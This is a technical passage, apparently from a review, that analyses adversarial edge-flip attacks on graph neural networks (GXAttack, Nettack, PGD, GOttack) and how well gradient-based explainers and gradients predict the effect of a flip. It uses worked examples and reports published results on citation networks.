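| GNNExplainer | attack | 42.2 | 64.8 | 48.1 |
| Saliency | random | 18.8 | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| Saliency | attack | 41.5 | 53.5 | 55.3 |

The saliency results matter most here because saliency is the explainer closest to Zhang and colleagues' proof. Li and colleagues tested it on graphs they had made to mislead explainers that learn a mask. About half of the edges saliency chose still changed, even though none of the flips were designed against it. On MUTAG, two random flips replaced about a third of GNNExplainer's edges, so an explanation can change considerably without an attacker.

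In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of both the model and the explainer. Their attack, GXAttack, uses projected gradient descent to move PGExplainer's scores away from their original values while keeping the prediction steady. They tested it on a two-layer GCN and seven synthetic graphs of 59 to 1,018 nodes. They had planted the patterns that determine the labels, so they could measure an explanation's accuracy by its overlap with the true pattern, using the Jaccard index (the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either).

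GXAttack made between 3.3 and 7.0 edge flips on average and lowered explanation accuracy by between 0.09 and 0.27, depending on the network. On the network with the largest drop, accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.38. At most 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Fifteen random flips lowered accuracy by at most 0.04. Randomly rewiring 16 edges near the target lowered accuracy more than GXAttack did, but it also changed between 16% and 27% of the labels.

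The same edge flips also made other explainers less accurate. GNNExplainer's accuracy on that network fell from 0.71 to 0.40, although GXAttack targeted only PGExplainer. Integrated gradients was already less accurate than a random choice of edges before the attack, so the test provides little information about it.

A changed explanation can still be correct, because an added edge can contribute to the model's prediction. GXAttack shifted the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the model's computation had changed somewhat even where the predicted label had not. The drop in explanation accuracy is more worrying because the planted patterns still determined the correct labels. It shows that the explainer found less of the pattern, but not that the model was still using it.

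GXAttack's results are another reason to distrust cosine similarity. On the network where accuracy fell most, the explanations before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.975. Random flips produced a lower similarity, 0.945, while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

Later work has made explanations more robust, within limits. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier defences failed against the attacks from 2024. Its own method, XGNNCert, assigns every possible edge to a group and builds many partial graphs from the groups, so that each flip can affect only one partial graph. It then explains each partial graph separately and combines the explanations by vote. On one synthetic dataset, it guaranteed that at least two of the five true edges would stay in the explanation after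 any change to an average of 6.2 edges. The guarantee is for graph classification, not for the node predictions in Hypothesis 1.

### Why the gradient can jump

A ReLU's output is continuous at zero, but its slope jumps between 0 and 1 there. An edge flip that moves a hidden unit's input just past zero can therefore change the gradient-based ranking of edges while barely changing the margin.

Suppose the target has edges to papers P and Q but not to paper U, and the margin is

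m = 1 + ReLU(3A_P − 0.2A_U − 2.9) + 0.5A_Q

On the original graph, the expression inside the ReLU is 0.1, so the margin is 1.6. The gradient is 3 for P and 0.5 for Q, so saliency ranks P far above Q. Adding the edge to U changes the expression inside the ReLU to −0.1. The margin falls only to 1.5, but P's gradient drops to 0, so Q becomes the top-ranked edge.

The original ranking was misleading. Deleting P from the original graph would lower the margin by only 0.1, because the ReLU's output can't fall below zero, while deleting Q would lower it by 0.5. The explanation changed in this case because the gradient was a poor measure of P's contribution. The model's dependence on P hardly changed.

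Integrated gradients handles this example better because it averages gradients over many graphs. Starting from an empty graph, it scores P at 0.1 and Q at 0.5. After the attacker adds U, P's score falls to 0 and Q still ranks highest. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove the related result that the method gives the same scores for ReLU networks as for approximations that replace the ReLU with softplus, a similar function without a kink.

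GNNExplainer can make a small change in the gradient look larger. If the best weight depends on the gradient's sign, an edge's weight can drop from 1 to 0 when its gradient moves from slightly positive to slightly negative. Keeping only the top k edges has a similar effect with any method. If the fifth and sixth edges score 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change can swap them, and a list of the top five doesn't show how close they were.

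### Several explanations of one prediction

Sometimes a top-k list is arbitrary even when nobody changes the graph. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studied graphs with interchangeable parts, such as a molecule with two nitro groups in symmetric positions. Swapping the groups leaves the graph the same, so a GNN must treat them alike, and gradient-based explainers give them exactly equal scores. If the list has room for only one group, the software usually picks the one whose edges it happens to store first. In 6 of 25 such molecules, a ten-edge explanation included one nitro group and left out the other.

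Exact ties of this kind are probably rare on Cora. Two edges are interchangeable only if swapping them leaves both the target and the surrounding network unchanged, and any papers that trade places in the swap would have to match on all 1,433 word features. Such ties should be much more common in synthetic networks whose nodes have no features.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if a prediction has several smallest explanations, and every one of them changes when interchangeable parts swap places, then no rule can return a single smallest explanation and also treat interchangeable edges alike. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues' tie-breaking rule, which chooses the set that comes first by node number, gives a single answer only by favouring one of two edges that the model treats identically.

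Explainers that begin with random weights can also select different edges each time they run. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Kosan and others in which repeated runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.5, although the explanations were equally good by the usual measures. For two lists of the same length, that means sharing about two-thirds of their edges. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes a stability score for this kind of agreement between repeated runs on the same graph. Perfect stability does not mean an explanation is unique, because software that always breaks ties in the same order will select the same edges every time. Xu and colleagues found that choosing at random among interchangeable edges lowered stability to 0.80, but the explanations were no less faithful to the model.

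Explanations also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey describe a study in which Krishna and others compared six explanation methods on data other than graphs. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

The overlap between the edges an attack changes and the edges an explainer ranks highly is hard to interpret without knowing how much the explainer's results vary between runs. If two runs share two-thirds of their top edges, an attack that shares 60% with one run matches it almost as well as the other run does. The same 60% would show a real difference between the attack and the explanation if repeated runs always gave the same list and the edge scores were far enough apart to keep that list stable.

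When the disagreement comes from exact ties, Xu and colleagues suggest listing all the interchangeable edges together, which added an average of only 0.43 edges to each explanation in their tests. If an attacker deleted either of two interchangeable edges, the explanation would then include the deleted edge, whichever one the software listed first.

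## How well an edge gradient predicts a real edge flip

The proof of Hypothesis 1 relies on the piecewise linearity of a two-layer GCN with ReLUs to conclude that flipping edges with larger gradients does more damage. The GCN is piecewise linear in the node features, but not in the adjacency entries. A flip also moves an entry the full distance between 0 and 1, so the gradient can change along the way.

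For this reason, Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to treat features and edges differently. The attack selects its changes using a simplified GCN without ReLUs. This model's scores are linear in the features, so Nettack can use gradients to choose feature changes. For edges, it recomputes the target node's scores after each possible flip.

### Two layers make a quadratic

In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of certain GNNs with T layers is a piecewise polynomial of order T in the entries of the connection matrix, which represents the graph's edges. In these networks, every layer multiplies the nodes' features by the same connection matrix and then applies a piecewise linear function, such as learned weights followed by a ReLU. Each layer multiplies by the matrix once more, so a two-layer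 network's output can contain the square of an entry or the product of two entries.

If the network also has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its output), every term in the polynomial has order exactly T. Doubling every connection in a two-layer network, including self-loops, then multiplies the output by four, whereas an output linear in the connections would only double.

Gradient times input is an explanation method that multiplies each adjacency matrix entry by its gradient. For a polynomial whose terms all have order T, these products add up to T times the output, by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The scores for a two-layer network without biases therefore add up to twice the output, because each term contains two connections and the method credits both with the full term. Schnake and colleagues avoid this double counting by scoring whole walks through the graph instead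 of single edges.

In Kipf and Welling's GCN, the connection matrix is Â, whose entries are normalized by node degrees. The output is piecewise quadratic in the entries of Â, but computing each entry from the adjacency matrix A involves a square root and a division. The margin is therefore more curved than a quadratic as a function of A.

### A case in which the ranking is exact

The effect of a flip is easiest to work out in a two-layer GCN that has self-loops but doesn't divide by degree. If every ReLU is active (its input is positive) both before and after the flip, and the runner-up class stays the same, the two weight matrices act as one. Each paper j then has a score s_j, the amount its words add to the margin each time they reach the target.

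Words travel to the target in two steps. Each step either crosses an edge or stays in place by using a self-loop, so

m_v = Σ_j (number of two-step paths from j to v) · s_j

Let a be the adjacency entry for an edge between the target v and another paper u. Three kinds of path use this edge:

- The words of u reach the target in two ways, by crossing and then staying or by staying and then crossing.
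- The words of each of u's other neighbours reach the target once, through u.
- The target's own words go to u and come back, which crosses the edge twice.

The margin is therefore

m(a) = m(0) + L·a + c·a²

where L is 2s_u plus the scores of u's other neighbours, and c is s_v, the contribution of the target's own words along one path.

The edge is undirected, so A_uv and A_vu change together, and the gradient is L + 2c·a. For an absent edge this is L, which leaves out the round trip. For a present edge it is L + 2c, which counts the round trip twice. A real flip adds or removes it once. Adding the edge changes the margin by L + c and deleting it changes the margin by −(L + c), so in both cases

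real change = predicted change + c

If the gradient's sign favours the attacker, the predicted change is −|g| and the real change is exactly −|g| + c. The table gives three examples with c = 0.5.

| Paper | Edge now | Its score | Other neighbours' scores | Edge gradient | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | absent | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| H | present | 0.3 | none | 1.6 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
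| K | absent | −0.2 | none | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Because c is the same for every edge at the target, ranking these flips by |g| puts them in exactly the right order. But the gradient doesn't show where in that order to stop. The gradient predicts that adding the edge to K will harm the target, but adding it helps because |g| is smaller than c. K's words reach the target twice and take away 0.4, while the new round trip adds 0.5.

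If the target's own words count against its correct class, c is negative and every flip leaves the margin lower than the gradient predicts. Some flips that the gradient predicts will raise the margin therefore lower it, and an attacker who rules out flips by the gradient's sign would miss them.

The gradient is exact for edges that don't touch the target, because a path that ends at the target can cross such an edge only in its first step, which makes the margin linear in that edge's entry. Ranking both kinds of edge together by gradient can therefore put them in the wrong order. With c = 0.5, flipping an edge at the target with |g| = 1.0 lowers the margin by 0.5, while flipping an edge elsewhere with |g| = 0.8 lowers it by 0.8. An attack that changes only the target's own edges, which Zügner and colleagues call a direct attack, avoids this problem.

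The assumption that all ReLUs are active also matters. If some hidden units are off at paper u, the target's words can return only through the units that are on. Each neighbour then has its own value of c, and the ranking can fail even among the target's own edges.

### Dividing by degree

Degree weights cause another error, even with a single linear layer. Suppose a target's margin is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. The target scores 1 and its two neighbours score 2 and 0, so the margin is 1. An attacker can either add an edge to a paper that scores −0.2 or delete the edge to the neighbour that scores 2.

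For an average over d papers, the gradient of an edge is (s − m)/d, where s is the neighbour's score, m is the current average, and d is 3 here.

| Flip | Predicted drop | New average | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the paper that scores −0.2 | 0.40 | (1 + 2 + 0 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Delete the neighbour that scores 2 | 0.33 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

An attacker who followed the gradient would add the edge, although the deletion does much more damage. The gradient divides by the current number of papers, 3, but the average covers 4 papers after an addition and 2 after a deletion. In general, if the current number of papers is d, the real effect is the predicted effect times d/(d + 1) for an addition and d/(d − 1) for a deletion.

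In this model, the gradient always has the right sign. Ranking additions by gradient also gives the right order, and so does ranking deletions, because every flip of the same type has the same correction. The ranking can be wrong only between an addition and a deletion, and the risk is greatest for targets with few edges. If a target has four neighbours (d = 5), deleting an edge does 1.5 times as much damage as adding one with an equally large gradient. With 100 neighbours, deleting does 2% more damage.

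GradArgmax, the gradient attack that Dai and colleagues tested, did nearly as much damage as exhaustive search on citation networks. This may be partly because it was allowed only to delete edges, so it never had to compare deletions with additions.

Kipf and Welling's weights can also reverse the order of two additions, because they depend on the other paper's degree as well as the target's. Suppose an attacker of a one-layer linear GCN is choosing between two new neighbours for a target that already has three (d = 4). One candidate has no edges and a score of −1.0, and the other has eight edges and a score of −2.4.

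| Candidate | Weight used by the gradient | Weight after the flip | Predicted contribution | Real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other edges | 1/√(4·1) = 0.50 | 1/√(5·2) = 0.32 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Eight other edges | 1/√(4·9) = 0.17 | 1/√(5·10) = 0.14 | −0.40 | −0.34 |

The target's existing edges also lose weight when its degree rises, but by the same amount whichever paper the attacker connects to it. The paper with no other edges ranks first by gradient but second by actual effect. The gradient is computed with that paper's old degree of 1, counting the self-loop, and the new edge doubles it to 2.

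An attacker can avoid these errors with little computation if the model is simple enough. Zügner and colleagues proved a formula that updates the entries of Â² after a flip without multiplying the matrices again. It replaces the few terms in the old entry that involve the flipped edge's two nodes, then rescales the result for the new degrees. Updating each entry takes constant time. The result is exact for Nettack's simplified GCN but only approximate for a GCN with ReLUs.

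### When the gradient is zero

An edge can have a gradient of zero and still change the prediction. Suppose that a target's correct class has a score of 1.0 and two other classes have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so the margin between the top two is 0.4. An attacker can add an edge that raises the third class's score from 0.5 to 1.2 and leaves the other two scores alone. The prediction changes to the third class, even though the margin's gradient for that edge was zero.

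The margin's gradient with respect to this edge is zero because the margin doesn't depend on the third class while that class scores below the runner-up. But adding the edge raises the third class's score to 1.2, so the margin falls to −0.2 and the prediction changes. If the adjacency entry rises gradually and the score rises in proportion, the third class overtakes the runner-up when the entry reaches about 0.14. From then on the margin's slope is −0.7, which the gradient at zero doesn't measure.

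Computing the margin from probabilities, as Zügner and colleagues do, makes the gradient nonzero but not much more useful. In this example, the gradient predicts that the probability margin will fall by 0.03, but the margin falls by 0.22, from 0.14 to −0.08.

The attack in *The Confidence Trap* has this weakness. It must keep the predicted label unchanged, so it uses gradients to estimate whether flipping an edge would change the label. The estimate compares the most likely class only with the runner-up. In this example, it would correctly predict that the most likely class stays ahead of the runner-up, so the attack would treat the edge as safe to flip. But the flip changes the label, because another class overtakes both.

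An easy fix is to compute a separate gradient for each rival class, which on Cora means six gradients per edge instead of one. For the third class in the example, the gap to the correct class is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.7, so the predicted gap after the flip is −0.2, which is exactly right. Nettack also finds such edges, because it chooses the strongest rival class again after each flip it tests.

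ReLUs hide edges in a similar way, because a hidden unit that is off has a slope of zero even if one more edge would switch it on. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.3 − ReLU(0.5A_e − 0.1)

Without the edge, the expression inside the ReLU is −0.1, so the gradient is zero, and the margin is 0.3. Adding the edge raises the expression to 0.4 and lowers the margin to −0.1. A separate gradient for each class wouldn't help here, because the zero comes from the hidden unit, not from the choice of rival class.

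A real GCN has many hidden units, and usually some of them are active, so edges near the target rarely have a gradient of exactly zero. But the gradient of an absent edge leaves out any contribution from inactive units that adding the edge would activate.

### How large the errors are in practice

Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in the loss for several adjacency entries. The gradient was often a poor match, and in some of the plots its sign was wrong. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML by picking a node and sampling possible edges at random. For each node, they report several cases in which either the gradient had the wrong sign for a single flip, or flipping two edges together had the opposite effect to flipping each one separately. Both groups were looking for examples, so their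 results show that wrong signs occur on real graphs, but not how often.

Attack results give a better idea of how much the gradient's inaccuracy matters in practice. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which chooses changes by gradient, and with adding random edges between the target and nodes of other classes. They retrained the GCN after each attack, so these are poisoning results. The table gives the percentage of targets that the model still classified correctly. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

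| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random edges to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| FGSM | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack | 1 | 2 | 6 |

On the two citation networks, the gradient method (FGSM) was almost as effective as Nettack, which tests flips directly. On PolBlogs, FGSM was far worse than Nettack, and slightly less damaging than adding random edges to blogs of the other class. Zügner and colleagues attribute the gap between FGSM and Nettack to the use of gradients for discrete data.

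Even the citation results only weakly support Hypothesis 1, because FGSM and Nettack could both succeed on nearly every target while adding completely different edges.

### Following the gradient across the flip

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) plotted how the gradient for each of four edges changes as the edge's adjacency entry moves between 0 and 1. The gradient changed smoothly in all four cases, so its value at the edge's current state was a biased estimate of its average over that range. The estimate was too high for three edges and too low for the fourth.

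The average matters because it equals the real effect of adding the edge, provided that the calculation includes every value between 0 and 1. (Integrated gradients uses the same fact for a whole graph.) Liu and colleagues approximate it in three steps:

1. They compute the ordinary gradient for every pair of nodes and discard those whose sign is wrong for an attack.
2. They keep the 64 pairs with the largest gradients.
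3. For each of these, they average the gradient at entries of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and flip the edge with the largest average.

In the two-layer model without degree weights, this would reduce the error from c to c/5. Some error remains because the five values are centred on 0.6, while the gradient of a quadratic matches the real change exactly at 0.5. A single gradient at 0.5 would therefore have no error in that model, but it would have some error in a GCN with degree weights.

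Liu and colleagues let their attack change 5% of the edges before training and measured the accuracy of the retrained model. They then replaced the averaged gradient with the ordinary one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Gradient used | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
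| At the edge's current state | 74.6 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Averaged across the flip | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |

Averaging made the attack 4% to 15% more damaging, measured by the loss of accuracy. It also helped in three of four tests on GraphSAGE, another type of GNN. These modest gains probably understate the error in the ordinary gradient, because the attack still used that gradient to choose the 64 candidates. An edge with a gradient of zero and a large real effect would never have reached the averaging step.

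Liu and colleagues also found that random starting weights cause errors, separate from those caused by the size of a flip. They trained the same model 500 times from different starting weights and compared the gradients of two edges. The edge that was more damaging to flip had an average gradient of about 0.007 and the other had about 0.004, but the values varied so much that a single training run could rank them in the wrong order. This variation affects an evasion attacker who has to train a stand-in for the real model, but not one who knows the real model's weights. It would also lower the overlap between an attack and an explanation computed on two different models.

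### A direct test of single steps

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind Hypothesis 1, prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* that flipping the edge with the largest gradient can fail to help the attacker. They write the effect of a flip as the gradient plus a remainder, and the remainder is not guaranteed to be smaller than the gradient over a whole flip.

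The function x − x² + y² shows how a gradient can mispredict the effect of a flip. At x = y = 0, its slope is 1 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction, so an attacker using the gradient to increase the function would change x. But changing x from 0 to 1 leaves the function at 0, while changing y from 0 to 1 raises it to 1.

The same team compared single steps of two attacks, G-FairAttack and Metattack, on a Facebook network of 1,045 accounts. The aim was to make a model's predictions less fair, measured by the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. G-FairAttack calculates the effect of candidate flips directly, while Metattack uses gradients. Both attacks started each step from the same graph and trained model. G-FairAttack increased the unfairness in 28 steps and reduced it in one. Metattack increased it in five steps and reduced it in five.

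In this test, the gradient was no better than a coin toss at choosing a flip that would help, but the test favours direct calculation. It measures a flip's effect with the model's weights fixed, which is what the direct method calculates, whereas Metattack's gradient also accounts for retraining. The measure of unfairness may also have put the gradient at a disadvantage. It counts the predictions on each side of a threshold, so it changes in jumps and is harder than a margin to estimate from a gradient.

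First-order estimates remain in use despite these problems. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives one with a part for the change in the messages that nodes pass to each other and a part for the change in the model's weights if it were retrained. Only the message part matters in an evasion attack. Much like the edge gradient, it is a slope at the current graph, so it can have the same errors when an edge is fully added or removed.

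### Attention networks

Some GNNs don't set the weights of neighbours by degree. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a number z_u for each neighbour u from the features of the two nodes, and uses a softmax to turn these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

α_u = exp(z_u) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Graph transformers use a similar calculation. The slope of α_u with respect to z_u is α_u(1 − α_u), which is small when a node has many similar neighbours. With ten equal weights of 0.1, the slope is 0.09.

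The team behind Hypothesis 1 uses this to explain a failure of CF-GNNExplainer, the method that learns which edges to delete. On the Loan-Decision network, the method found deletions that changed 45% of a GCN's predictions. The team gives no results for it on a GAT or a graph transformer and says its search was often unstable on such models. By their account, the method passes its mask through a sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), whose slope is at most 0.25, and then adds the result to z_u. With ten similar neighbours, the two slopes together multiply the gradient by at most 0.0225, so the method gets only a weak signal about which edges to delete.

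The softmax is probably not the main reason the gradients shrink. If the neighbours' messages are h_u and their weighted average is h, the slope of the average with respect to z_u is α_u(h_u − h). With equal weights among d nodes, this is (h_u − h)/d, the same as the gradient in the simple averaging model above. So a softmax need not shrink gradients any more than ordinary averaging does. Part of the shrinkage is also accurate, because losing one of ten similar neighbours has little effect. And if every edge's gradient shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of the edges stays the same.

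A more serious problem is that setting the mask to zero doesn't delete the edge. It only removes the mask's contribution to z_u, so the neighbour still receives some attention. Suppose ten neighbours have equal weights and a full mask adds 1 to z_u. Setting one neighbour's mask to zero lowers its weight from 0.10 to 0.04, while deleting the edge would lower it to 0. The mask's gradient therefore describes a different change from deletion, however large that change is.

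Results for two other explainers that learn masks are mixed. Deleting the edges that GNNExplainer chose on Loan-Decision changed 16% of predictions for the GCN, 30% for the graph transformer and 1% for the GAT. For PGExplainer, the figures were 10%, 39% and 8%. Both methods did better on the transformer than on the GCN, which suggests that attention does not always make edge masks hard to learn.

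An edge gradient for attention networks can be defined more faithfully by multiplying each neighbour's exponential in the softmax by its adjacency entry. An entry of 0 then removes the neighbour completely. For a single attention layer in which a flip doesn't alter the other z values, the real effect of adding an edge is

real change = predicted change · (1 − α_new)

where α_new is the share of attention that the new neighbour receives once the edge is there. In the averaging model, every new neighbour receives the same share, so the error doesn't affect the order of the additions. With attention, the share differs from one candidate to the next.

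Suppose a target's current exponentials add up to 4. The first candidate neighbour has an exponential of 4 and a message 1.0 below the current average, and the second has an exponential of 1 and a message 3.2 below it. The gradient predicts drops of 1.0 and 0.8. But the first candidate would take half of the attention and the second a fifth, so the real drops are 0.50 and 0.64. The more attention a new neighbour would take, the more the gradient overstates the effect of adding it.

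## How attacks choose several edges

Even if the gradient correctly predicted the effect of each flip on its own, it might not identify the best set of several flips. A PGD (projected gradient descent) attack recomputes the gradients many times as the graph changes. Zhang and colleagues claim that it takes the top k edges, which would be true if it ranked the edges once, on the original graph. Some other attacks don't use edge gradients at all.

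### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the PGD attack on edges. It gives each pair of nodes a flip variable s_e, where 0 leaves the pair unchanged and 1 flips it. Values in between produce a fractional graph:

A′_e = A_e + (1 − 2A_e) · s_e

With s_e = 0.3, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and a present edge drops to 0.7. The flip variables may add up to at most k. The attack repeats three steps:

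1. It computes the gradient of the attack's loss f with respect to every flip variable on the current fractional graph. (Here, a lower f means a more successful attack.)
2. It moves all the variables at once, to a_e = s_e − η · ∂f/∂s_e, where η is the step size.
3. It projects the result back onto the budget. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. If the total is still more than k, the attack instead subtracts the same number μ from every a_e before this clipping, with μ chosen to make the total exactly k.

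Finally, the attack chooses whole flips by treating each variable as the probability of a flip. Xu and colleagues used these probabilities to draw 20 random sets of flips, discarded those over budget, and kept the set with the lowest loss.

The first step favours the top-ranked edges. If every variable starts at 0 and f is the margin, this step sets each a_e to η times the drop in the margin that the gradient predicts for changing edge e. The projection then subtracts the same amount from each value, so it can't reverse the order of two edges.

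A larger first step favours the flips with the largest predicted drops more strongly. Suppose three flips have predicted drops of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the budget is one flip. With η = 1, the projection subtracts 0.25 and leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With η = 4, the step gives 3.6, 2.4 and 0.8, which the projection turns into 1, 0 and 0. In general, the first step selects exactly the top k flips if η times the gap between the k-th and the next predicted drop is at least 1. Xu and colleagues started with η = 200, so a gap of 0.005 would be enough.

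The second step uses different gradients because the graph has changed. In the example with η = 1, the graph now contains 65% of one flip and 35% of another. If the gradients never changed, the attack would end with the original top k edges. But in a GCN, each edge's gradient depends on the weights of other edges, so the ranking can change from step to step.

The random sampling at the end can change the choice again. Suppose the variables for three edges finish at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, with a budget of two. A random draw selects the first and third edges without the second with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the chance of drawing that pair at least once in 20 draws is 98%. If that pair does the most damage, the attack will return it, even though the third edge had the lowest value. Sampling tests whole flips, but it can't select an edge whose variable is 0.

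### An example with three edges

Suppose a target has scores of 1.0 for its correct class y, 0.6 for class b and 0.5 for class c. An attacker can add two of three edges. Edge 1 lowers y by 0.35 and b by 0.15, edge 2 raises b by 0.1, and edge 3 raises c by 0.3. The effects on each class add up.

| Edges added | y | b | c | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
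| 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

On the original graph, b is the runner-up, so the margin's gradients are −0.2 for edge 1, −0.1 for edge 2 and 0 for edge 3. An attacker who adds the top two edges in this ranking, edges 1 and 2, doesn't change the prediction.

An attacker who recomputes the gradients after adding edge 1 does better. Class c is now the runner-up, so the gradient is 0 for edge 2 and −0.3 for edge 3. The attacker therefore adds edge 3, which changes the prediction.

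Edges 1 and 3 are also the only counterfactual explanation in this example, because no single edge and no other pair changes the prediction. An explainer that reported the two highest-ranked edges on the original graph would therefore miss this pair, as the attacker does. The example also violates the assumption of diminishing returns in Zhang and colleagues' argument, because edge 3 lowers the margin by 0.20 on its own but by 0.30 after edge 1 is changed.

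Recomputing the gradients doesn't always help, because PGD on this margin also ends with edges 1 and 2. The variable for edge 1 grows twice as fast as the one for edge 2, so b stays ahead of c and edge 3 never gets a gradient, unless a step lands on an exact tie. To reach the better pair, the attack would have to shift weight gradually from edge 2 to edge 3. That would raise the margin from 0.10 to about 0.11 before lowering it to −0.15, and gradient descent stops at such a barrier. An attack that adds edge 1 completely before recomputing the gradients avoids it.

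### Margin or cross-entropy

Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for the correct class. Its gradient combines the gaps between the correct class and all its rivals:

∂L/∂A_e = −Σ p_c · ∂(z_y − z_c)/∂A_e, summed over every class c other than y

Each rival counts in proportion to its probability, whereas the margin considers only the strongest rival. With two classes, the two losses rank edges identically. With three or more, they may not:

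| Edge | Predicted drop in margin | Predicted rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 |

On the original graph here, cross-entropy ranks edges 1 and 3 first, and they are the pair that works. In other cases it is a worse guide than the margin. Suppose the class scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and an attacker can raise either the second score by 0.2 or the third by 0.4. Cross-entropy ranks raising the third slightly higher (0.072 against 0.066), but that leaves the margin unchanged, while raising the second would halve it.

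An explainer and an attack that use exact gradients from the same model and graph can therefore pick different edges if one uses the margin and the other uses cross-entropy.

Xu and colleagues tried both losses. They computed the margin from probabilities, which gives edge 3 in the example a small gradient. PGD would then choose edges 1 and 3 if it took small steps. But their step sizes start at 200 and shrink slowly, so it would choose edges 1 and 2 in the first step and keep them.

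In their experiments, the choice of loss mattered less than how the attack chose edges. They attacked all the nodes of a trained GCN at once, with a budget equal to 5% of the existing edges. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified. The greedy attack makes whole flips instead of adjusting all the flip variables together.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
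| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD with margin | 27.8 | 37.1 |

PGD did better than the greedy attack here, unlike in the three-edge example. But this test involves hundreds of flips shared among many nodes, so it doesn't show which method is better for changing one prediction with five flips.

### One edge at a time

GradArgmax, the greedy attack by Dai and colleagues, doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' argument because the graph changes after each flip, so not all of the attack's gradients come from the original graph.

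Chen and colleagues' fast gradient attack (FGA) uses the target's cross-entropy and recomputes all the gradients on the changed graph after each flip. Its first flip is always the top flip in the original ranking, provided that the ranking uses the same loss and leaves out flips with the wrong sign. FGA's choice therefore matches the ranking by definition when the budget is one flip, but with a budget of five, only the first flip is guaranteed to match.

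Nettack also makes one change at a time, but it tests whole flips instead of ranking edges by gradient. According to Chen and colleagues, it considers only edges that fit the network's existing pattern of node degrees. In the three-edge example, flipping edges 1, 2 and 3 would lower the margin by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, so an attacker who tests whole flips chooses edge 1, then edge 3.

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) adds a structural filter. It counts how often each node occupies each of 73 possible positions, called orbits, in connected groups of five nodes. It considers only nodes whose two most common positions are orbits 15 and 18. Both orbits are at the tip of a chain-like group, three or four edges away from another tip. The attack then calculates the loss after each remaining flip on a GCN without ReLUs, much as Nettack does, and makes the most damaging one.

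Alom and colleagues chose these orbits after finding that existing attacks often connect targets to such nodes. The table gives their results for Nettack. BlogCatalog is a network of bloggers.

| Dataset | Share of all nodes (%) | Share of Nettack's first choices (%) | Share of second choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 22.0 | 51.6 | 61.3 |
| PolBlogs | 9.4 | 97.5 | 60.0 |
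| Pubmed | 20.1 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

Nettack chose nodes at the tips of chains far more often than chance would predict on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, but not on Pubmed. It may choose them partly because they tend to have few edges, and a GCN gives such neighbours more weight.

Sharing a structural role is also a much weaker match than being the same edge. About 600 papers belong to the favoured group in Alom and colleagues' version of Cora, so two attacks that each picked one at random would choose the same paper only about once in 600 tries.

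GOttack and Zhang and colleagues' explainer added different edges to paper 1978 in Cora. In a successful attack that Alom and colleagues illustrate, GOttack connected it to paper 387. The explainer, which takes its candidate additions from GOttack, connected it to paper 190. The two teams trained separate models, which could account for some of the difference.

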